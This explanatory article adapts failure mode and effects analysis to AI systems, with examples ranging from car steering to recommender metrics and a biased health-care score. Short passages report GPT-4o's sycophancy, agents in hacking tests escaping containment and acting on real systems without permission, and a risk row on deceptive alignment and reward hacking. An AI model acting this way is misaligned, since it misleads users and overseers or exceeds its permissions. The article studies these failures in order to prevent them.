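# Failure-mode analysis of AI systems: tracing what a success metric rewards

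## Failure-mode analysis, and systems that are trained to a score

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering procedure for working out how a system could fail, usually while it is still being designed. The analyst lists the system's parts, steps or functions and records how each could fail, why, what would follow, and what safeguards already exist. In most versions, the analyst also scores each entry and addresses the highest-scoring ones first. The space, nuclear and car industries each developed their own form of FMEA, and engineers have since begun applying it to machine learning.

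Developers build machine-learning systems by repeatedly adjusting them to improve a score. This raises a difficulty that steering gear does not, because the same behaviour that earns a system a high score can also harm people.

### Origins and varieties

According to *FMEA/FMECA*, a guidance page from Britain's Ministry of Defence, the US military set out the procedure in MIL-P-1629, dated 9 November 1949. It was meant to determine how equipment failures would affect a mission and the people and machinery involved. NASA and the aerospace industry adopted it in the 1960s, during the Apollo programme, and car makers followed. But the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide prepared for the US Air Force, credits NASA with the invention, which is hard to believe given the 1949 date. Barsalou (2024), in *75 Years of FMEAs*, notes that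 some writers credit Ford with creating the method in 1977, although both Ford and Toyota were using it before then. The later military standard, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), replaced two earlier ones, and in 1993 the Reliability Analysis Center still described its procedures as the most widely accepted in military and commercial industry.

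The varieties differ first in what the analyst lists. In a functional FMEA, the analyst lists functions from a block diagram, such as "regulate the voltage". The Reliability Analysis Center recommends this form early in a project, before anyone has chosen the components. A hardware FMEA needs a finished drawing or parts list, and the analyst works upward from the smallest part.

Car makers also analyze the product and its production separately. A design FMEA covers the product as designed, and its rows may be functions or parts. A process FMEA covers manufacturing and assembly, and a typical entry might be a sprayer that applies too little protective wax to a door panel. Barsalou reads the oldest analyses as more like today's design FMEA, though process FMEA now gets most of the attention.

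### One row of a worksheet

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods and Their Integration* (Shefa and Topcu, 2025) describes a generic six-step procedure. The analyst breaks the system down into functions, establishes the failure modes, finds their causes, traces their effects, scores them and proposes actions. The results go into a worksheet with one row for each cause of each failure mode.

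*Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Barry, Davis and Willmer, 2008) contains a design FMEA that three Ford employees prepared for the steering system of a 2005-model vehicle. One of its rows, on corrosion, shows how the columns fit together.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Provide directional control of the vehicle to the driver |
| Failure mode | Complete loss of steering control |
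| Effect | No directional control |
| Severity (S) | 10 |
| Cause | Corrosion |
| Occurrence (O) | 3 |
| Current controls | Supplier's recommendation; vehicle corrosion test; salt spray on gear and linkage |
| Detection (D) | 3 |
| Risk priority number (RPN) | 10 × 3 × 3 = 90 |
| Recommended action | Improve corrosion protection on the linkage studs |
| Action taken | Geomet coating on the studs |
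| Revised scores | 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 |

The function comes first because everything else depends on it. Shefa and Topcu define a failure mode as any way in which a part, or a step in a process, might not perform its intended function. The failure mode is what an observer would see go wrong, and the cause is why it goes wrong. In the Reliability Analysis Center's example of a transistor, the failure mode is an open circuit and the cause is a crack in the silicon. One failure mode can have many causes. Barry and colleagues list ten for complete loss of steering, including foreign objects lodged in the mechanism and badly connected joints, and each has its own scores.

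An effect is a consequence of the failure mode, first locally and then for the whole system and the people it affects. A control is any measure that prevents the failure mode, detects it or limits its effect. The controls here are mostly tests that Ford would run before selling the vehicle.

The three ratings usually run from 1 to 10. ReliaSoft's *Xfmea Report Sample* (2003), a worked example based on a car-industry guideline, gives a typical set of scales. A severity of 1 means no discernible effect, and 10 means that the failure, without warning, endangers safe operation or breaches regulations. An occurrence of 1 means at most 0.01 failures per thousand vehicles, and 10 means 100 or more. If Ford's engineers used the same scale, their 3 for corrosion means about one vehicle in two thousand. A higher detection score means that the problem is less likely to be caught. A score of 1 means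 that the controls will almost certainly catch it, and 10 means that they cannot, or that there are none.

The risk priority number is the product of the three ratings,

RPN = S × O × D,

so it lies between 1 and 1,000. Analysts traditionally rank failure modes by it, although AIAG (2008), the manual of an American car-industry body, suggests not relying on it as the main measure of risk, and in Ford's own worksheet one cause of a mere pull to the side scores 336 while no cause of complete steering loss scores above 100.

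The last columns record what the team did. The coating lowered the occurrence and detection ratings from 3 to 2. Severity stayed at 10 because losing the steering is just as bad when it happens less often. It is common for severity to stay the same after a fix. In ReliaSoft's sample, raising the upper edge of the wax coating on a car door by 125 millimetres cuts the risk priority number for one cause of corrosion from 294 to 28 without changing the severity rating.

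### How a model is trained

A machine-learning model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input into an output. A training program sets the parameters, so nobody writes the rules by hand. It repeatedly runs the model, scores the output, and shifts the parameters slightly to improve the score. Developers call the score a loss if it measures error, which training reduces, and a reward if it measures success, which training increases. A language model, for example, is first trained with a loss that is large whenever the model gave a low probability to the word that came next in a text.

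Training on a reward is called reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains it with a thermostat that at first turns the heater on and off at random. The thermostat receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many rounds of trial and error, it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm, because those actions brought more reward. The reward doesn't account for fuel, so if two policies held the temperature equally well and one burned twice as much gas, training would not favor the one that burned less.

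For a thermostat, a programmer can write the reward in one line. No one can do that for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of chat assistants use human judgements instead, in a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is a kind of fine-tuning, meaning further training of a model that already has general abilities. Lambert divides it into three steps:

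1. Developers train a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text.
2. People compare answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. From these choices developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a number.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more probable.

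The usual way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives as the common basis for reward modelling. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means that about 88 raters in 100 would pick A. Developers fit the reward model so that these chances agree with the recorded choices as closely as possible. In the third step, training then looks for the behaviour that gives the largest average value of

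r(answer) − β × (distance from the starting model).

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the model the developers started with, and they choose its strength, β. With a small β, the model can drift further if that increases the reward.

The penalty is there because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective". A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of an outcome that is harder to measure. RLHF uses raters' choices as a proxy for good answers, and the reward model's scores as a proxy for raters' choices. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on training against such a reward model. People preferred the results at first, but further training eventually led to over-optimisation, where a higher score no longer means a better answer.

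In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. When one user described feeling like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful". Such behaviour can arise without any component breaking, because, as Lambert explains, preference data can reinforce it by giving too much weight to supportive or confident answers and too little to accurate ones.

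### Two rows for one recommender

The steering worksheet assumes that harm begins when a function is not performed or is performed badly, so for each function the analyst asks how the system could fail to deliver it. With a trained system, the analyst also has to ask what harm the system could do while delivering exactly what its developers measure.

A recommender is software that picks which videos or articles a person sees next. Suppose its developers train it on clicks and also use clicks as its success metric, the quantity by which a system, or the team behind it, is judged to be doing well. The clicks are supposed to stand for the intended outcome, which is that people find things they are glad to have seen. The two rows below are invented for illustration.

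| | Ordinary failure mode | Metric-driven failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Failure mode | Returns no results | Raises clicks by showing content users later regret |
| Cause | Server crash or empty index | A click counts the same whether or not the user is glad of it afterwards |
| Effect on users | A blank page | Lost time, regret, eventually distrust |
| Effect on the metric | Clicks fall at once | Clicks rise |
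| Usual control | Error alarm and a stored backup list | Monitoring of clicks, which shows an improvement |

Any competent analyst would find the failure in the first row. It is easy to notice, engineers know how to fix it, and better engineering makes it rarer. The second row is a metric-driven failure mode, in which the system meets its success metric in a way that causes harm. The cause is not a defect in the usual sense, since the training did what it was meant to do. More or better training on the same clicks may well make the failure worse.

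Reward hacking, a better-known term, is narrower than metric-driven failure mode. It means raising a training reward in a way the designers did not intend, whereas a metric-driven failure mode can arise without a training reward. For example, a product team that tests page layouts and keeps whichever gets the most clicks can end up with the same regretted content without using a learning algorithm. Both cases involve optimisation pressure, which is anything that pushes a metric up, including product experiments, staff targets and the habits of competitors.

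The second row can be written as an ordinary failure if the function is defined as "show people things they will be glad to have seen", because regretted content fails to perform that function. This fits the definition in Shefa and Topcu, which refers to *intended* functions, and it is why FMEA can be extended at all (though critics who think it suits only hardware would disagree). But before the row can be written this way, somebody must have separated the intended outcome from the metric and noticed a behaviour that serves one at the expense of the other. Those steps are hard, and the classical procedure offers little help with them.

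Hardware analysts can often look up failure modes. The Reliability Analysis Center publishes a catalogue of them, with each mode's share of observed failures. For relays, 55 per cent of failures are failures to trip, 26 per cent are trips that should not have happened, and 19 per cent are short circuits. The catalogue's entry for software divides failures among design changes, design errors, user error and documentation error. These categories do not cover software that does damage by working as designed. For a trained system, the analyst has to derive the candidate failure modes from the metric.

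An analysis that covers both kinds of row therefore runs in this order:

1. Choose the scope: the model alone, the pipeline that produces it, the product, or the organisation around it.
2. Describe the success metric exactly, along with its intended outcome and the optimisation pressure on it.
3. List the behaviours that would raise the metric, harmful ones included.
4. Draw a causal diagram to test whether the system has an incentive towards each behaviour.
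5. Follow the effects over time, since regret and distrust may come long after the click.
6. Check by experiment whether the behaviour appears.
7. Score the failure modes.
8. Choose controls, and check what behaviour each control would itself reward.

Ford's engineers also set a scope, traced effects, ran tests, assigned scores and chose controls, so they would recognise the first step and most of the last four. Steps 2 to 4 and the check on what a control rewards have no real counterpart in the classical procedure. No single published standard contains the whole sequence. Anyone who follows it has to say which steps come from published methods and which only connect those methods, and has to label every invented score as illustrative.

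## Deciding what to analyse: the model, the pipeline, the product or the organisation

Ford's engineers could determine the scope of their steering analysis from a drawing. A trained system has several possible boundaries, and an analyst who chooses the wrong one can complete every row of the worksheet and still miss the harm.

When developers train a recommender on clicks, the model's function is to predict what people will click, and it does this well even when it serves content they later regret. An analyst who looks at the pipeline, meaning all the steps from gathering data to monitoring the finished model, finds the decision to count a click as success. Looking at the product brings in the users, so the analyst can record their regret in the effects column. An analyst who looks at the organisation can also record why nobody has replaced the metric, for example because the team's annual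 targets are in clicks.

Engineers have published versions of FMEA for all of these scopes. The versions differ in how much work they take and in how easily they miss a metric-driven failure.

### Treating the pipeline as a production line

*Introducing The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (April 2025), applies process FMEA, the form car makers use for manufacturing, to the development of machine-learning models. Most of the group worked at Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks. Their method treats the eleven-step training pipeline as the assembly line and the model as its product. Two months later, at Torc's online *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, Schmitt explained the reasoning that a good process should produce a good model.

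1. Collect data requests. The team defines the problem and specifies the data it needs. A vague request leaves gaps in the training data.
2. Collect data. Rare situations may be missing from what the vehicles record.
3. Ingest data. Engineers bring everything into one store, where camera and radar recordings may turn out to be slightly out of step.
4. Validate data. Engineers check for errors, such as readings from a dirty sensor.
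5. Preprocess data. They clean the data and convert it into a form that suits training.
6. Train the model. It may overfit, which means that it matches the training examples closely but does badly on new ones.
7. Tune the model. Engineers adjust the settings that training itself leaves fixed.
8. Analyse the model. They measure its performance, and a single metric may give an incomplete picture.
9. Deploy the model. It may need more memory than the hardware has.
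10. Validate the model. Test data that resembles the training data too closely gives false confidence.
11. Analyse feedback. The team watches how the model performs in use, since performance may decline as conditions change.

At Torc, deployment comes before validation because deploying a model means moving it from the cloud to the vehicle's own processor, where the team tests it before any vehicle uses it on the road. The control in one of the deployment rows is that the model should not keep learning after deployment, because nobody would have tested what it learned. This would be a big change for a recommender that updates itself on each day's clicks, but it would let the team examine new behaviour before users encounter it.

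Schmitt and colleagues also published a worksheet with much of the work already done. It contains failure modes, causes and controls for every step, and the team adds the scores. Each entry goes with a guide word, a short prompt such as "missing" or "too little" that the analyst applies to the step's function. These are three of the rows for preprocessing:

| Guide word | Failure mode | Cause | Control |
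|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Insufficient preprocessing | Poor handling of missing values, which can introduce bias | Standard procedures for cleaning data |
| Incorrect | Insufficient preprocessing | Wrong normalisation or scaling, which distorts relationships in the data | Automated feature engineering |
| Too little | Insufficient preprocessing | Inadequate feature engineering, which weakens the model | A record of all transformations |

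Normalisation puts quantities such as speed and distance on comparable scales. Feature engineering means choosing and constructing the model's inputs. The worksheet's controls match their causes only loosely. For example, a record of transformations makes bad feature engineering easier to trace but doesn't improve it. A team that uses the worksheet as a checklist should therefore question each control before giving it a favourable detection score.

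The method is most useful when a problem could have started in several places. Krzysztof Pennar, one of its designers, gave an example at the Torc event. When a vehicle's model behaves incorrectly, a safety analysis may simply recommend better training data, even though the data may be fine and the labellers may have repeatedly made the same mistake. An analyst who goes through the pipeline step by step could find that labelling mistake.

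The 2025 version barely covers the goal of training, however. Its control for over-reliance on a single metric is to use several, which helps only if they can move in different directions. The recommender's clicks, viewing time and return visits might all rise with the same content that users later regret. Schmitt and colleagues noticed that their failure modes fell into three groups: problems with data, limitations of the model and problems of deployment. A recommender can still do harm with accurate click data, a well-fitted model and a trouble-free launch, and that failure doesn't clearly belong in any of the three groups.

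### A step for the reward signal

*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a revision published a year later, partly fills the gap. It adds two steps to the pipeline and illustrates them with a self-driving vehicle and a humanoid robot. The pipeline now begins with "Step Zero", in which the team defines the problem and analyses the hazards of the whole system. The designers had said in 2025 that their worksheet was no substitute for a hazard analysis. In the new Step 5, the team constructs the ground truth or the reward signal. Ground truth means the answers used as correct in training, such as a person's label of "cyclist" on part of an image.

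Step 5 matters because an analyst doing a process FMEA lists each failure mode against a step, and each step has a function. No step in the 2025 pipeline had the function of producing the score. The training step took the score as given, so an analyst would naturally list only failures to learn it well. Once building the reward signal is a step, its function is to give high scores to the outcomes people want and low scores to the rest. The analyst can then apply the guide words to that function, as to any other. Lambert's thermostat reward, for instance, fails under "missing" because it leaves out fuel.

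The rows below do the same for the recommender. They are invented for illustration and do not come from the published worksheet.

| Guide word | Failure mode of the reward signal | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No penalty for content that users regret | The product never follows up after a click | Training favours regretted content |
| Incorrect | An accidental tap scores as a success | Every tap counts | Training favours items that people open by mistake |
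| Too little | Scores reflect the tastes of a minority | A few heavy users produce most of the clicks | Other users see content that suits the heavy users |

The worksheet now lists the click metric as something that can fail, with causes that a team can act on. Two gaps remain. First, the reward that trains a model may differ from the metric managers use to judge the product. For example, a team might train on viewing time but decide whether to launch by counting new subscriptions. The subscription count then needs a row too, perhaps under Step Zero. Second, guide words help an analyst find a flaw in a signal but don't show how a system would exploit it.

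*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes an entry of this kind to show how FMEA might apply to advanced AI. The component is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The failure mode is deceptive alignment, which usually means that a model behaves well in training because this serves a different goal that it pursues later. The cause is that training rewards outputs that trick the human reviewers, and the effect is that the system takes harmful actions nobody asked for, causing economic or physical damage. Touzet and colleagues rate severity as catastrophic, occurrence as low but above zero, and detection as extremely low, which means a detection score close to 10 on the usual scale.

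An analysis of success metrics should turn up causes like the one in this row, but that cause is far from enough to establish the failure mode listed with it. A model that earns reward by fooling reviewers may only have learned to write confident wrong answers, with no hidden goal. That milder failure should have its own row, with users acting on false information as the effect, and a team could test for it by checking approved answers against the facts. Putting both failures in one row would also give harms of very different size a single severity rating. Touzet and colleagues offer the row only as an example in a comparison of techniques, so its ratings are not estimates from data.

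### Starting from what the product does

All of this assumes access to the pipeline. A company that rents a model usually can't see how the supplier gathered the data or built the reward, but it can still analyse what its own product does.

Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, worked out how to do this for products that contain AI. They treat the system as a black box, which means that the analyst looks only at inputs and outputs. Their starting point was a list in the 2019 FMEA handbook from AIAG and its German counterpart, VDA, which gives seven ways for a function to fail:

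- no function, as when a device stops working
- partial function, such as reduced performance
- degraded function, where performance falls over time
- intermittent function, which starts and stops at random
- unintended function, such as operation without a command
- exceeding function, above the acceptable limit
- delayed function, after the intended time.

Campean and colleagues added an eighth item, early function, to the list and tried it on cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the car's speed to match. Drivers had complained of harsh braking when the system read a limit that was too low, and of missed signs that left the car above the legal limit. The analysis starts before anyone has chosen a camera or a neural network. It needs only the two outputs of the sign-reading function: the speed limit and the distance in metres to where it begins.

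The two outputs fail differently. The speed limit is categorical (it takes one of a fixed set of values), so it is either right or wrong. Campean and colleagues therefore class a wrong value as a partial function and drop "degraded" and "exceeding" for that output. Distance is continuous, so "exceeding" still applies. The system may read the limit correctly but place its start too far ahead, and the car then slows down too late. They also added "early" as a failure mode because, under the old list, one team might call a signal that came too soon "unintended" while another called it "intermittent".

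The analyst then traces the effects and marks any failure that threatens safety or breaks the law. Later, the analyst adds failures inside the system, such as a blurred camera image, as causes. If the input to a function is already wrong, the analyst assigns the failure to the function that produced the input, so that the same problem is not listed several times.

With eight prompts and two outputs there are at most sixteen questions, so the method takes little effort, and engineers who know nothing about neural networks can take part. But there is little evidence that it works. The designers tried it on one case, which they chose themselves, and call the result a preliminary validation. They did not compare teams that used the longer list with teams that used the old one.

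Its weakness here comes from the handbook's rule that an analyst should measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function. If the recommender's function is to obtain clicks, the possible failures are no clicks, too few clicks or late clicks. Too many clicks could count as "exceeding", but only if somebody had set an upper limit, and few product teams would. If the function is to show people things they will be glad to have seen, a regretted video is a wrong output and the analyst finds it straight away. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how the function was worded before the analysis started.

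### From a faulty component to weak oversight

Some failures can't be traced to a single part of a system. For example, a maintenance assistant might retrieve an outdated procedure, a language model might present it as current, and a technician might follow it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) use this example in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* to explain why checking one component at a time is not enough. Their AI-FMEA sorts failures into four levels, from a technical component up to the organisation in charge.

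They apply the levels to incidents in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) affected real systems outside the test while being tested on their hacking ability. The developers had reduced or switched off the usual safeguards for these tests.

| Level | Typical failures | The incident at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | Wrong prediction, unsupported text, faulty retrieval or infrastructure | The agent finds a network route out of the test environment |
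| 2. Operational loop | Wrong tool, skipped check, failure to stop | It carries on past the intended boundary |
| 3. Agent conduct | Unauthorised action, dishonesty, breach of privacy | It affects real systems without permission |
| 4. Network and governance | Poor handoffs between agents, misaligned incentives, weak oversight | Oversight of the test environment proves weak |

Levels 2 and 3 are easy to confuse. At level 2, the analyst examines whether the agent carried out its checks and obeyed its stopping rules during its routine of sensing, thinking and acting. At level 3, the analyst examines whether the agent had the authority to act as it did. An agent could follow all its stopping rules and still do something it had no permission to do, if nobody had written a rule for that case.

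Placing one incident at all four levels is useful mainly because each level points to a different repair. Engineers can close the network route, make the stopping checks work and restrict the agent's permissions, and managers can make someone responsible for checking the test environment. A team that worked only at level 1 would close that route and fix others only after an agent had found them.

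The placement is not entirely consistent. The faulty component is the environment that left a way out open; the agent hardly failed as a component by finding it. Pan and colleagues also discuss the incident at all four levels, but their worksheet has a row for it, "evaluation-containment failure", only at levels 3 and 4. The row's causes are reduced safeguards, an unintended route out and an overlap between test targets and real ones. Its warning signs include traffic across the boundary, and its controls include a list of permitted destinations and automatic isolation of the agent.

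One would expect a bad success metric to come under governance, and Pan and colleagues do list misaligned incentives at level 4, but they mean incentives in networks of several agents, which may lead to collusion or false agreement. For a single model, the closest entry is "objective mismatch", which they give as a cause of overconfidence. None of the twelve failure modes in their summary worksheet describes a lone recommender that raises clicks with content people regret. Pan and colleagues do include organisational conditions that affect whether a team catches a failure, such as unclear escalation paths and weak control of changes. An analyst would have to add rows for conditions that can help to produce a failure, such as a sales target or a bonus.

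### Choosing a scope

The table compares the four approaches. Its effort ratings are rough judgements from how much an analyst has to examine.

| Approach | What the analyst divides up | Effort | Knowledge of the model required | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML FMEA | The training pipeline | High, though the worksheet comes partly filled in | Full access to data, training and deployment | In the 2025 version, flaws in the reward; in both, unforeseen ways of exploiting it |
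| Function taxonomy (Campean and colleagues) | The product's outputs | Low | None, but a precise statement of the function | Any harm that the stated function leaves out |
| AI-FMEA (Pan and colleagues) | Four levels, from component to governance | High | Records of tool use, permissions and oversight | A single system that does harm by meeting its metric |
| Risk-modelling row (Touzet and colleagues) | One training mechanism | Low for one row | How the reward works and how a model might exploit it | Failures elsewhere, and milder ones with the same cause |

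There is little direct evidence on how much effort FMEA takes. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guidance page from Australia's national science agency, describes the method as relatively easy to use and good at finding problems early. But by the time of its online event, Torc had been trying ML FMEA on a model for several months. Both can be true, since one row is easy to fill in but a pipeline needs a great many. CSIRO also warns that FMEA works from the bottom up and can miss complex failures of the whole system.

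An analyst can use more than one scope. At the Torc event, Schmitt described how ML FMEA fits inside an analysis of the complete system, which provides severity ratings for the parts and receives occurrence ratings from them. For the recommender, only a study of users can establish how bad a regretted click is, while the pipeline determines how often one occurs.

For a metric-driven failure, it makes sense to start with the product, because it is the smallest scope that includes the people who might be harmed. The analyst has to state the product's purpose before listing any failures. The analyst can next examine the step that builds the reward signal, if the team has access to it. The analysis can then expand to the organisation's targets and experiments, which may raise the metric even if the model never changes. The model has the clearest boundary and the best measurements, but an analysis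 confined to it would count a rise in clicks as an improvement because it leaves out the people who might be harmed.

A narrower scope is enough for some jobs. For example, *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts FMEA to decide which failures of deployed agents need attention first.

### Who should take part

A group from several departments normally carries out a process FMEA, and Schmitt and colleagues keep that arrangement. Schmitt said at the Torc event that machine-learning developers and safety assessors have different vocabularies and often talk past each other. The worksheet gives them a common vocabulary. Domain experts are useful from the first step because they know which situations the data has to cover.

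*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) recommends a wider group, with people from engineering, product, operations, safety, legal and policy. The paper summarises a panel on robots and self-driving vehicles at a car-industry congress. The panel reasoned that risks can arise at the boundaries between teams, for example when a company deploys a strong model but nobody has arranged to monitor it.

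The team analysing a success metric should also include someone who sets or reports it, because engineers may not know which figures promotions and budgets depend on. It should include someone who deals with complaints, who will have heard about harms the metric doesn't measure. If the model is trained on human ratings, a rater can describe what the instructions reward in practice and where raters take shortcuts. CSIRO warns that the analysis can be no better than the team's expertise. This is especially important for success metrics, because there is no catalogue of metric-driven failures to make up for a missing expert.

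The person who is responsible for the metric has a conflict of interest, so they should explain the metric but not make the final judgement on whether meeting it does harm.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448, UL 4600, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/IEC TR 5469 come up regularly in this field. All four bear on the safety of machine learning, but their requirements are looser than the phrase "required by the standard" suggests.

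ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. According to Schmitt and colleagues, it requires developers to identify how a function may be inadequate, including through the specification of its machine learning, and an annex describes the need to analyse the training process. This is promising for metric-driven failures, since a badly chosen reward is a flaw in the specification. But a presenter at the Torc event said the standard deals with misuse only if nobody alters the system. His example of a case it excludes was a driver who hangs two drink cans on the steering wheel to satisfy the sensor that checks for hands. The sensor reading is a proxy for a driver in control, and the driver has found an easier way to produce it.

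UL 4600 requires developers of autonomous products to argue, with evidence, that their product is acceptably safe. Schmitt and colleagues report that, for machine learning, this includes showing that testing follows best practice, that the training and test data are acceptable, and that the system can cope with variation in its data. An FMEA could supply some of this evidence, but they do not list it among the requirements.

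ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. Developers are meant to use it with ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the older standard for electronic faults in cars. According to the engineering-software company Ansys, its clause on safety analysis covers several techniques, including FMEA and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its causes. So a manufacturer needs a safety analysis but can choose a method other than FMEA. According to a slide deck from Jama Software (2025), the document defines AI safety in terms of unreasonable risk from AI errors. An analyst who wants to include a metric-driven failure therefore has to argue that it counts as an error even though the system did what its training rewarded.

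The closest match is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, which applies across industries. Its contents list, published by Standards Australia, includes a section on process FMEA for the offline training of AI. But as a technical report it sets no binding requirements, and Schmitt and colleagues found little guidance in it on how to carry out the procedure, which is partly why they designed ML FMEA.

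In the 2026 revision, Schmitt and colleagues matched the outputs of their method to requirements in all four documents. The mapping should save a vehicle maker some work, but the method's own designers produced it, and an assessor may not accept it. The two road-vehicle documents do not cover a company that makes a video recommender or a chat assistant, and the other two do not require such a company to carry out an FMEA.

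## Describing the success metric and what pushes it up

Once the team has chosen a scope, it has to write down exactly what its success metric is. A name such as "clicks" or "engagement" is too vague. Two analysts could report clicks for the same recommender and get different numbers because one counts accidental taps and the other doesn't. Accidental taps belong in the list of failure modes only if the metric counts them.

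The form below covers one metric, and its answers for the recommender are invented. Most of its lines adapt questions from the design process in Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023), which deals with measurement in fields from education to medicine. The line on how hard and how fast something pushes the metric up is an addition, because a training program can respond to a metric far more quickly than a sales team can. The form doesn't come from an FMEA standard.

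| Line | Question | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quantity | What counts, out of what total, and what scores nothing? | Clicks per 100 videos shown, accidental taps included |
| Intended outcome | What should the number stand for? | People find videos they are glad to have seen |
| Links | What has to happen between the outcome and the number? | A person would enjoy a video → recognises this from its title and picture → clicks |
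| Optimiser | Who or what pushes the number up? | The training program, the product team, the people who make the videos |
| How hard and how fast | How many alternatives compete, and how often does the winner change? | Training every night; twenty page layouts tested each month |
| Period | When does the counting stop? | At the end of the visit |

Tracing the links between the intended outcome and the metric takes the most work. The analyst starts from the outcome and writes down each event that has to happen before the number moves, because at any of these steps the number can stop tracking the outcome. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes researchers who looked for the entries in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors, though none of them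 makes sense as a risk factor. The records showed only who had received a stroke diagnosis, which requires seeing a doctor and having the right tests, so the model had largely learned to recognise people who use a lot of health care.

A correlation doesn't establish a causal link. In one of Manheim's examples, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions. The students ask more questions, but some of these get in the way of learning, because asking questions doesn't help by itself.

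The optimiser line should include people outside the company, because they can raise the metric without access to the model. Thomas and Uminsky, for example, describe marketplaces that sell fake reviews and followers to anyone who wants to rank higher on a platform.

The period over which a metric is measured matters because some outcomes take years to appear. The American bank Wells Fargo measured long-term customer relationships by cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers. Under intense pressure to raise cross-selling numbers, staff opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Each new account raised the count immediately, but the damage to the relationship came later.

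### One product, several metrics

Most products need several copies of the form. Developers train a model on one number, compare it with other models on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), and use a third number to decide whether it is fit for release. The product team then runs experiments to choose between versions, and the company watches its revenue. For the recommender, the stack might look like this, with every entry invented:

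| Metric | Exact quantity | Who or what pushes it up | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 1 for a click, 0 otherwise | The training program | Every night |
| Benchmark | Share of past clicks the model predicts correctly | Researchers comparing designs | Weekly |
| Release test | Share of 5,000 test recommendations that break no content rule | The team that wants to launch | Every release |
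| Product experiment | Viewing time per user over 14 days | Managers choosing between versions | Twice a month |
| Revenue | Advertising income | Executives, through budgets and targets | Quarterly |

All five numbers can shape the product, including the four that the model never trains on. They can also conflict, as when longer videos raise viewing time but reduce clicks. The analyst should find out which number takes priority in a conflict, because that is the one the product is most strongly optimized for.

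Release tests show why the description of the measured quantity needs to be exact. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, a document on the model's safety testing, the main metric for one group of tests is called "not_unsafe" and measures whether the model avoided output that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The form should include both facts, along with the fact that the metric doesn't measure helpfulness, since a refusal would presumably pass.

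### A health score that predicted cost

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, predictions and objective, and the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get all of this information, which is enough to fill in the whole form.

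| Line | Health-care risk score |
|---|---|
| Exact quantity | Accuracy in predicting a patient's total medical spending over the year |
| Intended outcome | Extra care goes to the patients with the greatest health needs |
| Links | Illness → treatment → insurance claims → spending |
| Optimiser | The manufacturer's training program, and an industry that compared products on the same measure |
| How hard and how fast | Training on national data; a published comparison of ten widely used algorithms; new scores each enrolment period |
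| Period | One year |

Cost was a reasonable choice because insurers already record it, sicker people cost more on average, and the care programme was partly meant to save money. But it failed as a proxy for need because Black patients received less treatment than equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, they cost $1,801 less a year on average. The researchers suggest several reasons, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores in the top 3 per cent. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

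The obvious controls did little to reveal or correct the disparity. The manufacturer had left race out of the inputs, but the cost records still reflected it. A check of the predictions against actual costs found almost no bias. Among the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Doctors also reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. But enrolled patients were 19.2 per cent Black, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

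Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a correction in two ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

| Method of selecting the top 3 per cent | Share of Black patients |
|---|---|
| The commercial score | 17.7% |
| The same score after simulated swaps | 46.5% |
| A new model trained to predict total cost | 14.1% |
| A new model trained to predict chronic conditions | 26.7% |

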